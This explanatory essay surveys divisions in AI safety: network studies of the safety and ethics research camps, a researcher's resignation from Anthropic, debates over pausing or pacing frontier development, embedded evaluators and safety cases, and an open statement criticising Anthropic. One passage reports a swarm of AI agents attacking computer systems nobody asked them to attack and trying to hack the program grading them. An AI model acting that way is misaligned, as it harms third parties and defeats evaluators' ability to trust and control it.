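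Funding reinforced these ties. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, expanded the community through grants until the exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes a field with one main donor, in which government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That change may loosen the ties, since a national institute has less reason than a private donor to consider which forums an applicant reads.

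Employers also divide safety researchers. *What holds AI safety together?*, by two doctoral students in social science, maps the 1,815 people who wrote 200 safety papers. Over 95% of them belong to one connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the most papers but are less central to the network than the leading universities. People with several affiliations provide much of the connection, and many of them moved between universities and companies in mid-career. The students picked the 200 papers by hand, partly from reading lists compiled by safety researchers, so they may have missed work at the edges of the field.

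Nobody has studied the ethics camp this closely, a gap that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note. Northeastern University's *Network and semantics analysis of the AI ethics field* is one attempt to map that camp's collaborations. Ethics researchers may turn out to be just as insular. According to *Studying People to Study AI*, the safety camp has broadened to include technical work on governance and older ideas from system safety, partly in response to criticism that it was homogeneous.

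### Homophily among six authors

Network studies can measure the separation by homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal write about safety, and Dee, Eli and Fay write about ethics. Each has written a paper with both colleagues in their own group, which makes six links, and Ana and Dee have also written one together. Six of the seven links are within a group, so homophily is 86%.

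That number means little without a baseline. Six people form 15 possible pairs, six of which are within a group. If links formed regardless of group, 40% of them would be within groups on average.

Researchers usually find the baseline with a null model, a randomised version of the network that shows what chance would produce. One kind keeps the links and shuffles the labels. Of the ten ways to split these six people into two groups of three, the real one gives 86% and the other nine give 29% or 43%. A random split would match the real one a tenth of the time, which is too often to rule out luck. Ruling it out is much easier with thousands of authors. The other common null model keeps each author's number of links but randomly changes whom they link to. It tests whether a result follows merely from some people having many co-authors.

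A study's choice of baseline can change its conclusion. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) used shuffled labels as the baseline for a network of computer scientists and found strong homophily by race among White, East Asian and Indian authors. It did not reproduce earlier findings that men prefer to write with men, possibly because those studies had not controlled for the network's structure.

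### How Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller applied these tools to safety and ethics in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025). They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning in general, five cover language technology, and the other three are AIES, FAccT and SaTML (a conference on secure machine learning). The 2025 papers from two of the largest, NeurIPS and ICML, were not yet available.

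Roytburg and Miller searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a trial on 225 papers of known type, the keywords matched 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but also about half of the unrelated ones. They therefore asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each of the roughly 11,800 papers that passed the keyword search was mainly about safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 91% of them and the other with 94%.

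A paper counted as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. Each author was labeled the same way, based on all their papers together.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

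Roytburg and Miller then dropped everyone who had only one paper, because they made the network too sparse to analyse. The remaining 4,564 authors form the main network, which links two people if they have written a paper together.

### The 83% figure and the authors in the middle

Roytburg and Miller's main result is a homophily of 83.1%, and they conclude that more than four in five collaborations join people who work exclusively on one field or exclusively on the other. Among links involving a safety author, 73.5% go to another safety author, and the equivalent share for ethics authors is 68.2%.

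The three percentages are consistent only if the network has no third group. For 73.5% of safety links to stay inside safety, there must be 2.77 safety–safety links for each link between a safety author and an ethics author. The ethics figure similarly requires 2.14 ethics–ethics links. Together, these make 4.92 in-group links out of 5.92, or 83.1%, which matches the third percentage. This calculation leaves out links to mixed authors, who make up 51% of the people in the network.

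Leaving out mixed authors can make the camps look much more separate. If three mixed authors are added to the network of six, each with one link to a safety author and one to an ethics author, only six of the 13 links, or 46%, join members of the same camp. Without the mixed authors, the figure is 86%.

The published labelling rule makes the result harder to interpret. A pure safety author has no papers that match an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author is the reverse. The two can't have written a paper together, because it would have had to match at least one of the keyword lists, and one of them would then not be pure. A network of only pure authors would therefore have a homophily of 100%. The real network has links between the camps, so Roytburg and Miller must have sorted at least some mixed authors into them, by a rule they don't give.

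So 83.1% probably describes people who lean towards one field, and it doesn't show that they work on nothing else. It is still well above the roughly 51% that two groups of about these sizes would reach by chance, and well outside the range of both null models. People who lean towards safety mostly write with others who lean the same way.

Not all mixed authors connect the two communities. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", so a study of biased hiring software that mentions validation counts as mixed. Authors with many papers also have more chances to match a word from the other list. The size of the mixed group is about as uncertain as the size of the gap.

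### Brokers and distances

Roytburg and Miller looked for brokers, people who connect two otherwise separate groups, by tracing the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics authors. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of those chains, and the top 5% on 88.1%. (The abstract attributes the second figure to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.) Roytburg and Miller infer that contact between the fields depends on a small number of people.

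Most of this concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. With the labels shuffled, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the paths between groups. In the small network, Ana and Dee are on every shortest path between the two groups, counting the people at the ends. When the labels are shuffled, they are still on 87% of such paths on average, because they are in the middle of the network whatever they write about. The difference of 1.7 percentage points in the real network is statistically significant but far too small to support the claim that a few go-betweens are indispensable.

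The evidence of fragility has the same weakness. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero, but it also fell to zero in both null models, presumably because they had removed the entire top 1%, about 46 of 4,564 people. Another of their tests is more persuasive. As they removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so prominent researchers seem to cross between the fields more than others.

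The number of co-authorship links separating two authors is better evidence of how separate the communities are. The table gives the share of author pairs connected within a limited number of links.

| Links allowed | Safety to safety | Ethics to ethics | Safety to ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled, a shortfall that chance would very rarely produce. But ethics authors are even less likely to reach one another, at 15.0%, because their part of the network is sparser. By seven links, the gap between same-camp and cross-camp pairs is no longer significant.

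The 21.5% is also puzzling. Shuffling gives every kind of pair the same expected reach, which is the average for everyone whose labels were shuffled. For two groups of these sizes, the five-link figures average only about 19%. The shuffle may have included mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and so more co-authors. If so, part of the shortfall arises because pure authors are less connected overall, and separation accounts for closer to two percentage points than five.

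At three co-authorship links, though, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are less likely to be connected than two researchers from the same camp. The study supports the conclusion that researchers tend to choose co-authors from their own side and that safety and ethics researchers are seldom close colleagues, but are not much further apart than other researchers when longer chains are included.

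### What counts as safety research

Roytburg and Miller's safety category only partly matches the camp that argues about extinction. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same years. They counted a paper as safety only if it dealt with aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and put general work on reliability in a separate class. Of the 1,882 papers they could match to Roytburg and Miller's safety category, only 27.3% met this definition. The two studies agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers.

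Much of the measured gap may therefore lie between ethics researchers and machine-learning engineers who make systems more robust, many of whom have probably never taken a position on catastrophic risk. The gap would disappear if safety research meant any project aimed at reducing harm from AI, because that would include work on fairness. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine this simple view in *What Is AI Safety?* and argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

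Using their narrow definition, Silva and Oduro found that safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics. The two camps could meet at general machine-learning and language conferences, where 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers appeared. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences in the sample.

Almost half the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy, while those at FAccT and AIES cover governance, participation and accountability. Even groups that attend the same events can fail to address each other's arguments, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "compartmentalized coexistence".

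The camps also use different evidence, as Silva and Oduro's figures show.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Some findings concern both safety and ethics. Several papers show that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave well, harm speakers of African American English. These harms are side effects of safety measures, yet the papers describe them as ethics problems. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Silva and Oduro argue that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves out harm to Black people. They acknowledge that their definitions classified most work on social bias as ethics in advance,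 but they coded the papers' vocabulary separately, so the count of three doesn't depend on those definitions.

Conference papers also poorly reflect what the safety camp fears most. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling uncooperative models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Many safety researchers post such work on forums and company websites, which these conference counts exclude.

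### Similar problems, different colleagues

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked outside conferences for safety research and found more overlap. They compared 1,770 papers from AIES and FAccT with 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk and remedy.

Safety and ethics researchers both worry about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, but often for different reasons. Safety researchers want to explain how a model works so they can prevent failures, while ethics researchers want explanations that help people hold someone responsible afterwards. Each field also uses methods that the other lacks. Safety research almost never involves affected people, and ethics research had not included monitoring a model's written reasoning.

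The texts of safety and ethics papers are also growing more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the two sets year by year. They found that similarity rose mainly because safety papers became more like ethics papers, but caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same. Silva and Oduro found that the share of safety papers that mention harm to people or social groups barely changed, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25. Safety researchers may therefore have adopted some of the vocabulary of ethics but not its concern for particular victims.

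This overlap is compatible with Roytburg and Miller's network, because people can work on the same problem for years without writing a paper together. But it makes the separation look more social than intellectual, as Roytburg and Miller suggest, and gives some support to their hope that shared venues would help.

### What co-authorship leaves out

Roytburg and Miller also say that the divide extends to policy. They cite the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which in their view concentrated on technical control and catastrophe and neglected bias. But people from both camps wrote the report together, including Bengio and Deborah Raji, who is known for auditing facial recognition software. Their collaboration does not appear in the network because the report was not a conference paper.

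Most political cooperation would also be invisible in co-authorship records, because experts sign letters, brief officials and testify at the same hearings without sharing a byline. Gebru and her colleagues endorsed some of the pause letter's proposals while attacking the letter. Senators, campaigners and lobbyists rarely write machine-learning papers. Co-authors may also remain opponents, as Kokotajlo and Narayanan did after their teams wrote an essay together.

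Co-authorship can suggest whose work a researcher knows and whom they would consult. Finding out whether the camps support the same laws would require looking at signatures, testimony and endorsements of particular bills.

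## The split over working with AI companies or stopping them

People who think AI could escape human control disagree about whether to work at the companies building it. Some hope to make the most dangerous systems safer from within, while others think the companies can move so fast only because skilled and worried people keep joining them. The safety camp has argued about this for years, and a resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought the argument to a much larger audience.

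### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from data. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he criticized their safety research as too weak for the pressure the companies were under, not as fake. He argued that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

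Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any person. He kept his job, and since the two men agreed about the risk and the state of the research, they probably differed over what leaving would achieve.

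In *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios interview, Coxon bases his case mostly on a prediction about Anthropic's conduct and offers no evidence of misconduct. In his four months there, he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He is a credible witness to how insiders think, and he described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he has nothing to gain from the company's valuation, though he still owns equity in OpenAI.

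### The case for building from inside

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends working inside the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that other organisations can also build powerful AI and will continue if a careful company withdraws, and he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. Opponents can accept this and still object that a strong competitor makes everyone else hurry. Amodei concedes this, saying that his strategy works better for the leading company but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

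Amodei also holds that developers' choices determine how dangerous AI is, and rejects the idea that the odds of disaster are fixed. He thinks that careful training, inspection of a model's internals and a willingness to hold models back can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, finds this largely true of today's systems. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complains that Amodei doesn't argue for the larger claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The rest of the defence depends on that claim, which is hard to be confident in given Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for superintelligence.

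Amodei answers the charge of speeding up the race with what he calls the Race to the Top, the idea that a company can show responsible practices are possible and use market pressure to spread them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but thinks it leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best current practices badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. The Race to the Top may therefore justify having a safety-minded company without justifying its effort to lead.

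Finally, the public has to believe that such a company will hold back when necessary. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Under that promise, Anthropic itself decides when the condition is met.

### The case for refusing

On the opposing side, Mowshowitz writes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. Believing that a rival would be worse might be such a reason, but if people at several companies believe this about one another, they will all continue.

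Refusers also think that regulating AI too little is a worse mistake than regulating it too much. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, the group behind the large survey of AI researchers, argues that the harm from too much regulation is minuscule by comparison. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she dismisses the fear that a society which stopped AI might never start again. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She thinks people would be unlikely to forget about something so useful.

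Amodei would say that Grace's argument understates the harm of delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an earlier essay from September (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases in five to ten years. If he is right, a long pause would lead to many preventable deaths, even if development eventually resumed. Grace's argument then holds only if the risk of extinction is large enough, or future generations count for enough, to outweigh those deaths.

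The refusers' remaining premise is that resignations and public warnings make governments more likely to act. Grace thinks many of her colleagues are wrong to treat the public as a wild god that one shouldn't wake. Coxon's post reached the public, with more than 115 million views within two days, but such attention may not lead to a law.

Many people on both sides want AI to slow down. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) that safe development requires progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capabilities when necessary. He published this in March, six months before Anthropic's chief executive called for something similar.

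### Amodei's plan and its opponents

Amodei's September essay appeared the weekend after Coxon resigned. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

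Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

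His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
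2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. For oversight, the first step mainly provides information and some judgement, but it gives the evaluators no power to stop a training run. Oversight gains some power at the second step, and more under the legislation that Amodei outlined in November, which would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He insists that pacing does not mean halting.

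*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it. Meta and Nvidia refused. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train models, so it has a commercial reason to dislike a slowdown. Meta's refusal is a bigger problem for the plan, because voluntary limits on the leading companies give a company that ignores them time to catch up.

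A campaign against safety advocates followed, and its funding is only partly known. Andreessen and Horowitz's gifts to Leading the Future show that opponents of AI regulation have a great deal of money for elections, but not who paid for this campaign.

Karpf has a different objection. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the company that is winning should help set the pace. Anthropic was then preparing to go public and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to suppose Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks people who take it seriously should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

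Some safety researchers who want a slowdown distrust one popular way to carry it out, which would require a company to make a safety case before deploying a model. A safety case is a structured argument that the model won't cause harm or escape control. If auditors find it unconvincing, development has to stop until the company answers them. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project, objects that deployment is only one source of danger. Thieves could steal a company's methods, for example, even if it never released the model. He also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Companies could then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of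 approval".

### Scott Alexander's "Against SURA"

By October, Scott Alexander thought too many safety advocates were demanding that the careful companies stop. Alexander, an essayist with a large following in the safety camp, co-wrote *AI 2027*. In "Against SURA", he named the position he opposed "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to the definition Mowshowitz quotes, its supporters think companies that take alignment seriously must stop regardless of what their rivals do. They also think these companies' employees should resign, including those who work on alignment, and that countries should restrict AI even if other countries race on.

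Alexander contrasts two plans. Plan A is a global pause, which he prefers and still wants people to work for. Under Plan C, which is for futures without a global pause, the companies most concerned about alignment try to get far enough ahead to slow down together near the dangerous point and use the time gained for safety work. In Mowshowitz's summary of the essay, Alexander thinks that Plan A will probably fail and that humanity's survival will often depend on Plan C. If the cautious people have all resigned by then, no one will be left at the leading companies to carry it out.

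Invented numbers show how much depends on the chance that Plan C would work. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give a 90% chance of a good outcome. Suppose also that SURA doubles the chance of a pause to 20% but drives away so many careful people that the chance of a good outcome without a pause falls by a fifth.

| Chance of a good outcome without a pause | Overall chance, no SURA | Overall chance, with SURA |
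|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.0% | 24.4% |
| 35% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 50.0% |

In the last row, for example, SURA gives 20% × 90% plus 80% × 40%, which is 50%. Two people who agree on every effect of SURA could still give opposite advice, because someone who gives Plan C a 50% chance should agree with Alexander, while someone who gives it a 10% chance should want people to resign.

They may not agree on those effects, though. Alexander argues that SURA is bad even for the chances of a global pause. If it doesn't raise them, it loses in every row. Mowshowitz isn't sure whether SURA would help or hurt Plan C, but he expects reasonable forms of it to help on balance. If they do no harm to Plan C, SURA wins in every row. He does accept what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of the hope lies elsewhere.

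The economics blogger Nicholas Decker supports Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026). He argues that safety measures such as monitoring and delay are costly, and that only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused now, trailing companies would catch up, and the most advanced AI would be built by companies that had to take more risks. But Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within at least the next three years. Someone who shared Hubinger's estimate could not be as relaxed about letting that time pass.

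Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the group Resolution, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he describes a better one, in which a frontier company stops its capability research, defines the pause to suit its own teams, and moves people to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If no other company follows, it starts training again. A company six months ahead that paused for two months would still be about four months ahead if its rivals kept to their previous speed, but a company level with its nearest rival would have no such margin.

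Alexander prefers a conditional promise, in which companies agree to stop if others do. Irving doubts that this is any easier to get. Before acting on the promise, a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors had really stopped, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. In Irving's version, the first move is simple, and the hard judgement about whether enough others have joined comes later.

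Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a different objection. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026), he argues, with only medium confidence, that Plan C is functionally the same as a plan for outright domination, because in both, people who are sure of their own goodness race to build powerful AI before the bad people can. He invokes Alexander's earlier writing on "asymmetric weapons", methods such as honest debate that work better for people who are right, whereas racing for a lead works equally well for anyone. Buterin traces the mistake to a change among AI intellectuals in the San Francisco Bay Area, who he thinks once tried to include everyone and now look after a small coalition.

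Alexander answered that he had repeatedly named a mutual pause as his first choice and a pause among the careful companies as his second. He denied that people who fail to get either should surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. For example, Alexander hates war but would not ask Ukrainians to desert their army, and he wants nuclear disarmament but would not ask one country to disarm while its enemies stayed armed.

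Ben Pace offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that had dealt with the cartels would surely arrest the citizens too. This case differs from Ukraine's mainly because Mexico has a government that can act against both groups, while Ukraine can't call on an authority that will disarm both armies. AI partly fits both cases, since the United States can restrain Anthropic and Meta by law but can only negotiate with China.

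Some people in this dispute have changed their positions. Seth Herd and a writer using the name cousin_it privately exchanged statements about whether to put effort into alignment or into slowing AI down, revising them until neither wanted to change anything more. They report in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) that each convinced the other on many points. Two willing participants are too few to generalize from, but they changed their views more than the forecasters did in 2023, perhaps because it is easier to compromise on how to divide effort than on the chance of extinction.

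### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an attack on the company. The same non-profit was behind the one-sentence warning about extinction that Amodei had signed in 2023. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape control, yet is racing "to build it first". They say it uses safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

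The wording lets people with incompatible beliefs sign. It mentions the danger of self-improving AI only as Anthropic's warning, so signatories need not believe in it. They also don't ask for a pause, a law or a boycott. The preamble says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but that it singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. Someone who thinks OpenAI is more dangerous could therefore sign without contradicting themselves.

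The site soon listed about 90 names from every camp. They included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who wants nobody to build superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on auditing algorithms, signed, as did Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the safety camp's philosophy, and the leaders of several PauseAI groups. Other signatories were Irving, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long doubted the industry's claims for its models. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that the members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*).

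Some of the charges are easier to check than others. The Center for AI Safety says that in February Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, by dropping unilateral commitments to pause. Readers can check this by comparing the two versions of the policy. The Center also says that the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, which amendments and letters to legislators can help to test. The words "quietly" and "self-serving" are claims about motive, which is rarely possible to establish from documents.

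Amodei gives Anthropic's side of the argument in his November essay. He says racing to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. He also publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without a federal law in their place. These positions count against the charge that Anthropic supports regulation out of self-interest, although a rule that is good for the public can also benefit a company that already follows it.

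Alexander's argument provides another defence. If AI companies will race whatever anyone says, driving employees and investors away from the most careful one helps its less careful competitors. The statement's supporters would need to show either that Anthropic isn't the most careful company or that its reputation for care is itself harmful. Some probably believe the latter. A trusted company may face less regulation, and its reputation helps it recruit researchers who would refuse to work for a less careful one.

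### Money, jobs and the missing names

Several well-known experts are missing from the list, including Bengio, Hinton, Bender, Gebru, Narayanan and Kapoor. Their absence doesn't mean they refused, because the site doesn't record who was asked to sign. Someone might also not have signed because they were busy, disliked attacking one company or thought the wording unfair.

Hendrycks has said that some groups declined to sign the declaration because they feared losing funding. As the organiser, he has a reason to attribute their absence to something other than the text. The list of signatories is consistent with his claim. Many are tenured or retired professors, whose salaries don't depend on AI philanthropy, and none lists a current post at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, METR or Coefficient Giving. But other reasons could also explain the absences. METR could hardly work as an impartial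 evaluator inside a company after signing a declaration that the company isn't safe, and employees of AI companies may agree with their employers. To corroborate Hendrycks's account, a group would have to say that it declined for fear of losing funding, or someone would have to produce a funder's warning.

There is enough financial dependence to make such a fear reasonable. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so employees with shares may become important donors as well. Even if none of these donors threatens anyone, an organisation that expects to apply for their money next year may decide that signing isn't worth the risk.

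Critics of the company have interests too. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's company xAI, signed the statement and now runs his own AI company. Decker, who took Alexander's side, had his essay sponsored by Mechanize, a start-up that advertised for engineers in the same post. He says his views are independent. Coxon gave up shares and was careful to say so. Such interests are a reason to check people's claims, but they don't make the claims false.

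### A ceiling that could rise

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limit would rise over time, but only when developers had shown that their safeguards were adequate for the next level. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

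Such a ceiling needs a measure that every company accepts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers its perplexity to 2. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number and usually improves as companies train larger models on more data.

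Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to manipulate, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company at the ceiling could therefore keep making its models more dangerous while their perplexity stayed the same.

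This was a much narrower disagreement than the one over SURA. Both companies said they wanted to pace development, and researchers can test Kaplan's objections by training models in different ways and comparing their abilities at equal perplexity. The companies would still have to decide who checks the figures and what happens to a company that goes over the limit.

### Questions of fact and questions of trust

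Some of the dispute over companies is factual. Irving's conditional pause would be a fairly direct test of whether rivals would slow down if a leading company paused. Researchers could also check Amodei's account of the Race to the Top by recording when each company adopted a safety practice and whether recruits had been asking for it. How likely anyone is to align superintelligence under Plan C is also a factual question, but perhaps nobody can answer it in time.

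Other parts of the dispute would remain after any such findings. If researchers solved alignment, so that AI did exactly what its developers intended, Karpf and Buterin would still object to a few companies deciding what to intend. The better alignment worked, the more power those companies would have. Soares, by contrast, thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, so even a company with perfect motives would cause a disaster by building it. He and Verdon could endorse the same statements about Anthropic, but evidence that reassured one might not reassure the other.

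Embedded evaluators can check some things that outsiders would otherwise have to take on trust, such as whether a company followed its own rules last month or trained a model that it had promised not to train. They couldn't report what the company's leaders would do with a two-year lead, because the leaders may not know either.

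## How division could weaken oversight, and how it could help

An evaluator's report from inside an AI company is useful to a government only if officials read it, believe it and can act on it. Quarrels among experts could interfere with all three. Talk of one danger may draw attention away from another, officials may stop trusting people who keep attacking one another, and companies that dislike regulation may quote one camp against the other. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and there is also a good case that governments are better off seeing experts disagree than seeing a show of unity.

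### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of extinction talk often say it draws money, talent and concern away from harms AI already causes. *Nature*'s editors made this argument in 2023. So did Gebru, who called the talk a diversion by people investing heavily in AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes the feared result as "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with speculative dangers. It also describes the complaint that the ethics camp's calls for justice or inclusivity give engineers nothing specific to build.

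In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument in steps. According to the argument, extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they push for self-regulation, helps companies turn the conversation to the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. These effects then distract people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

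They find little support for most of this. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a better explanation for that than fear of extinction. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they played down the risks. Companies still respond to present harms that hurt their brands, as Google did when it took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Politicians kept working on present harms too. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in the year he vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

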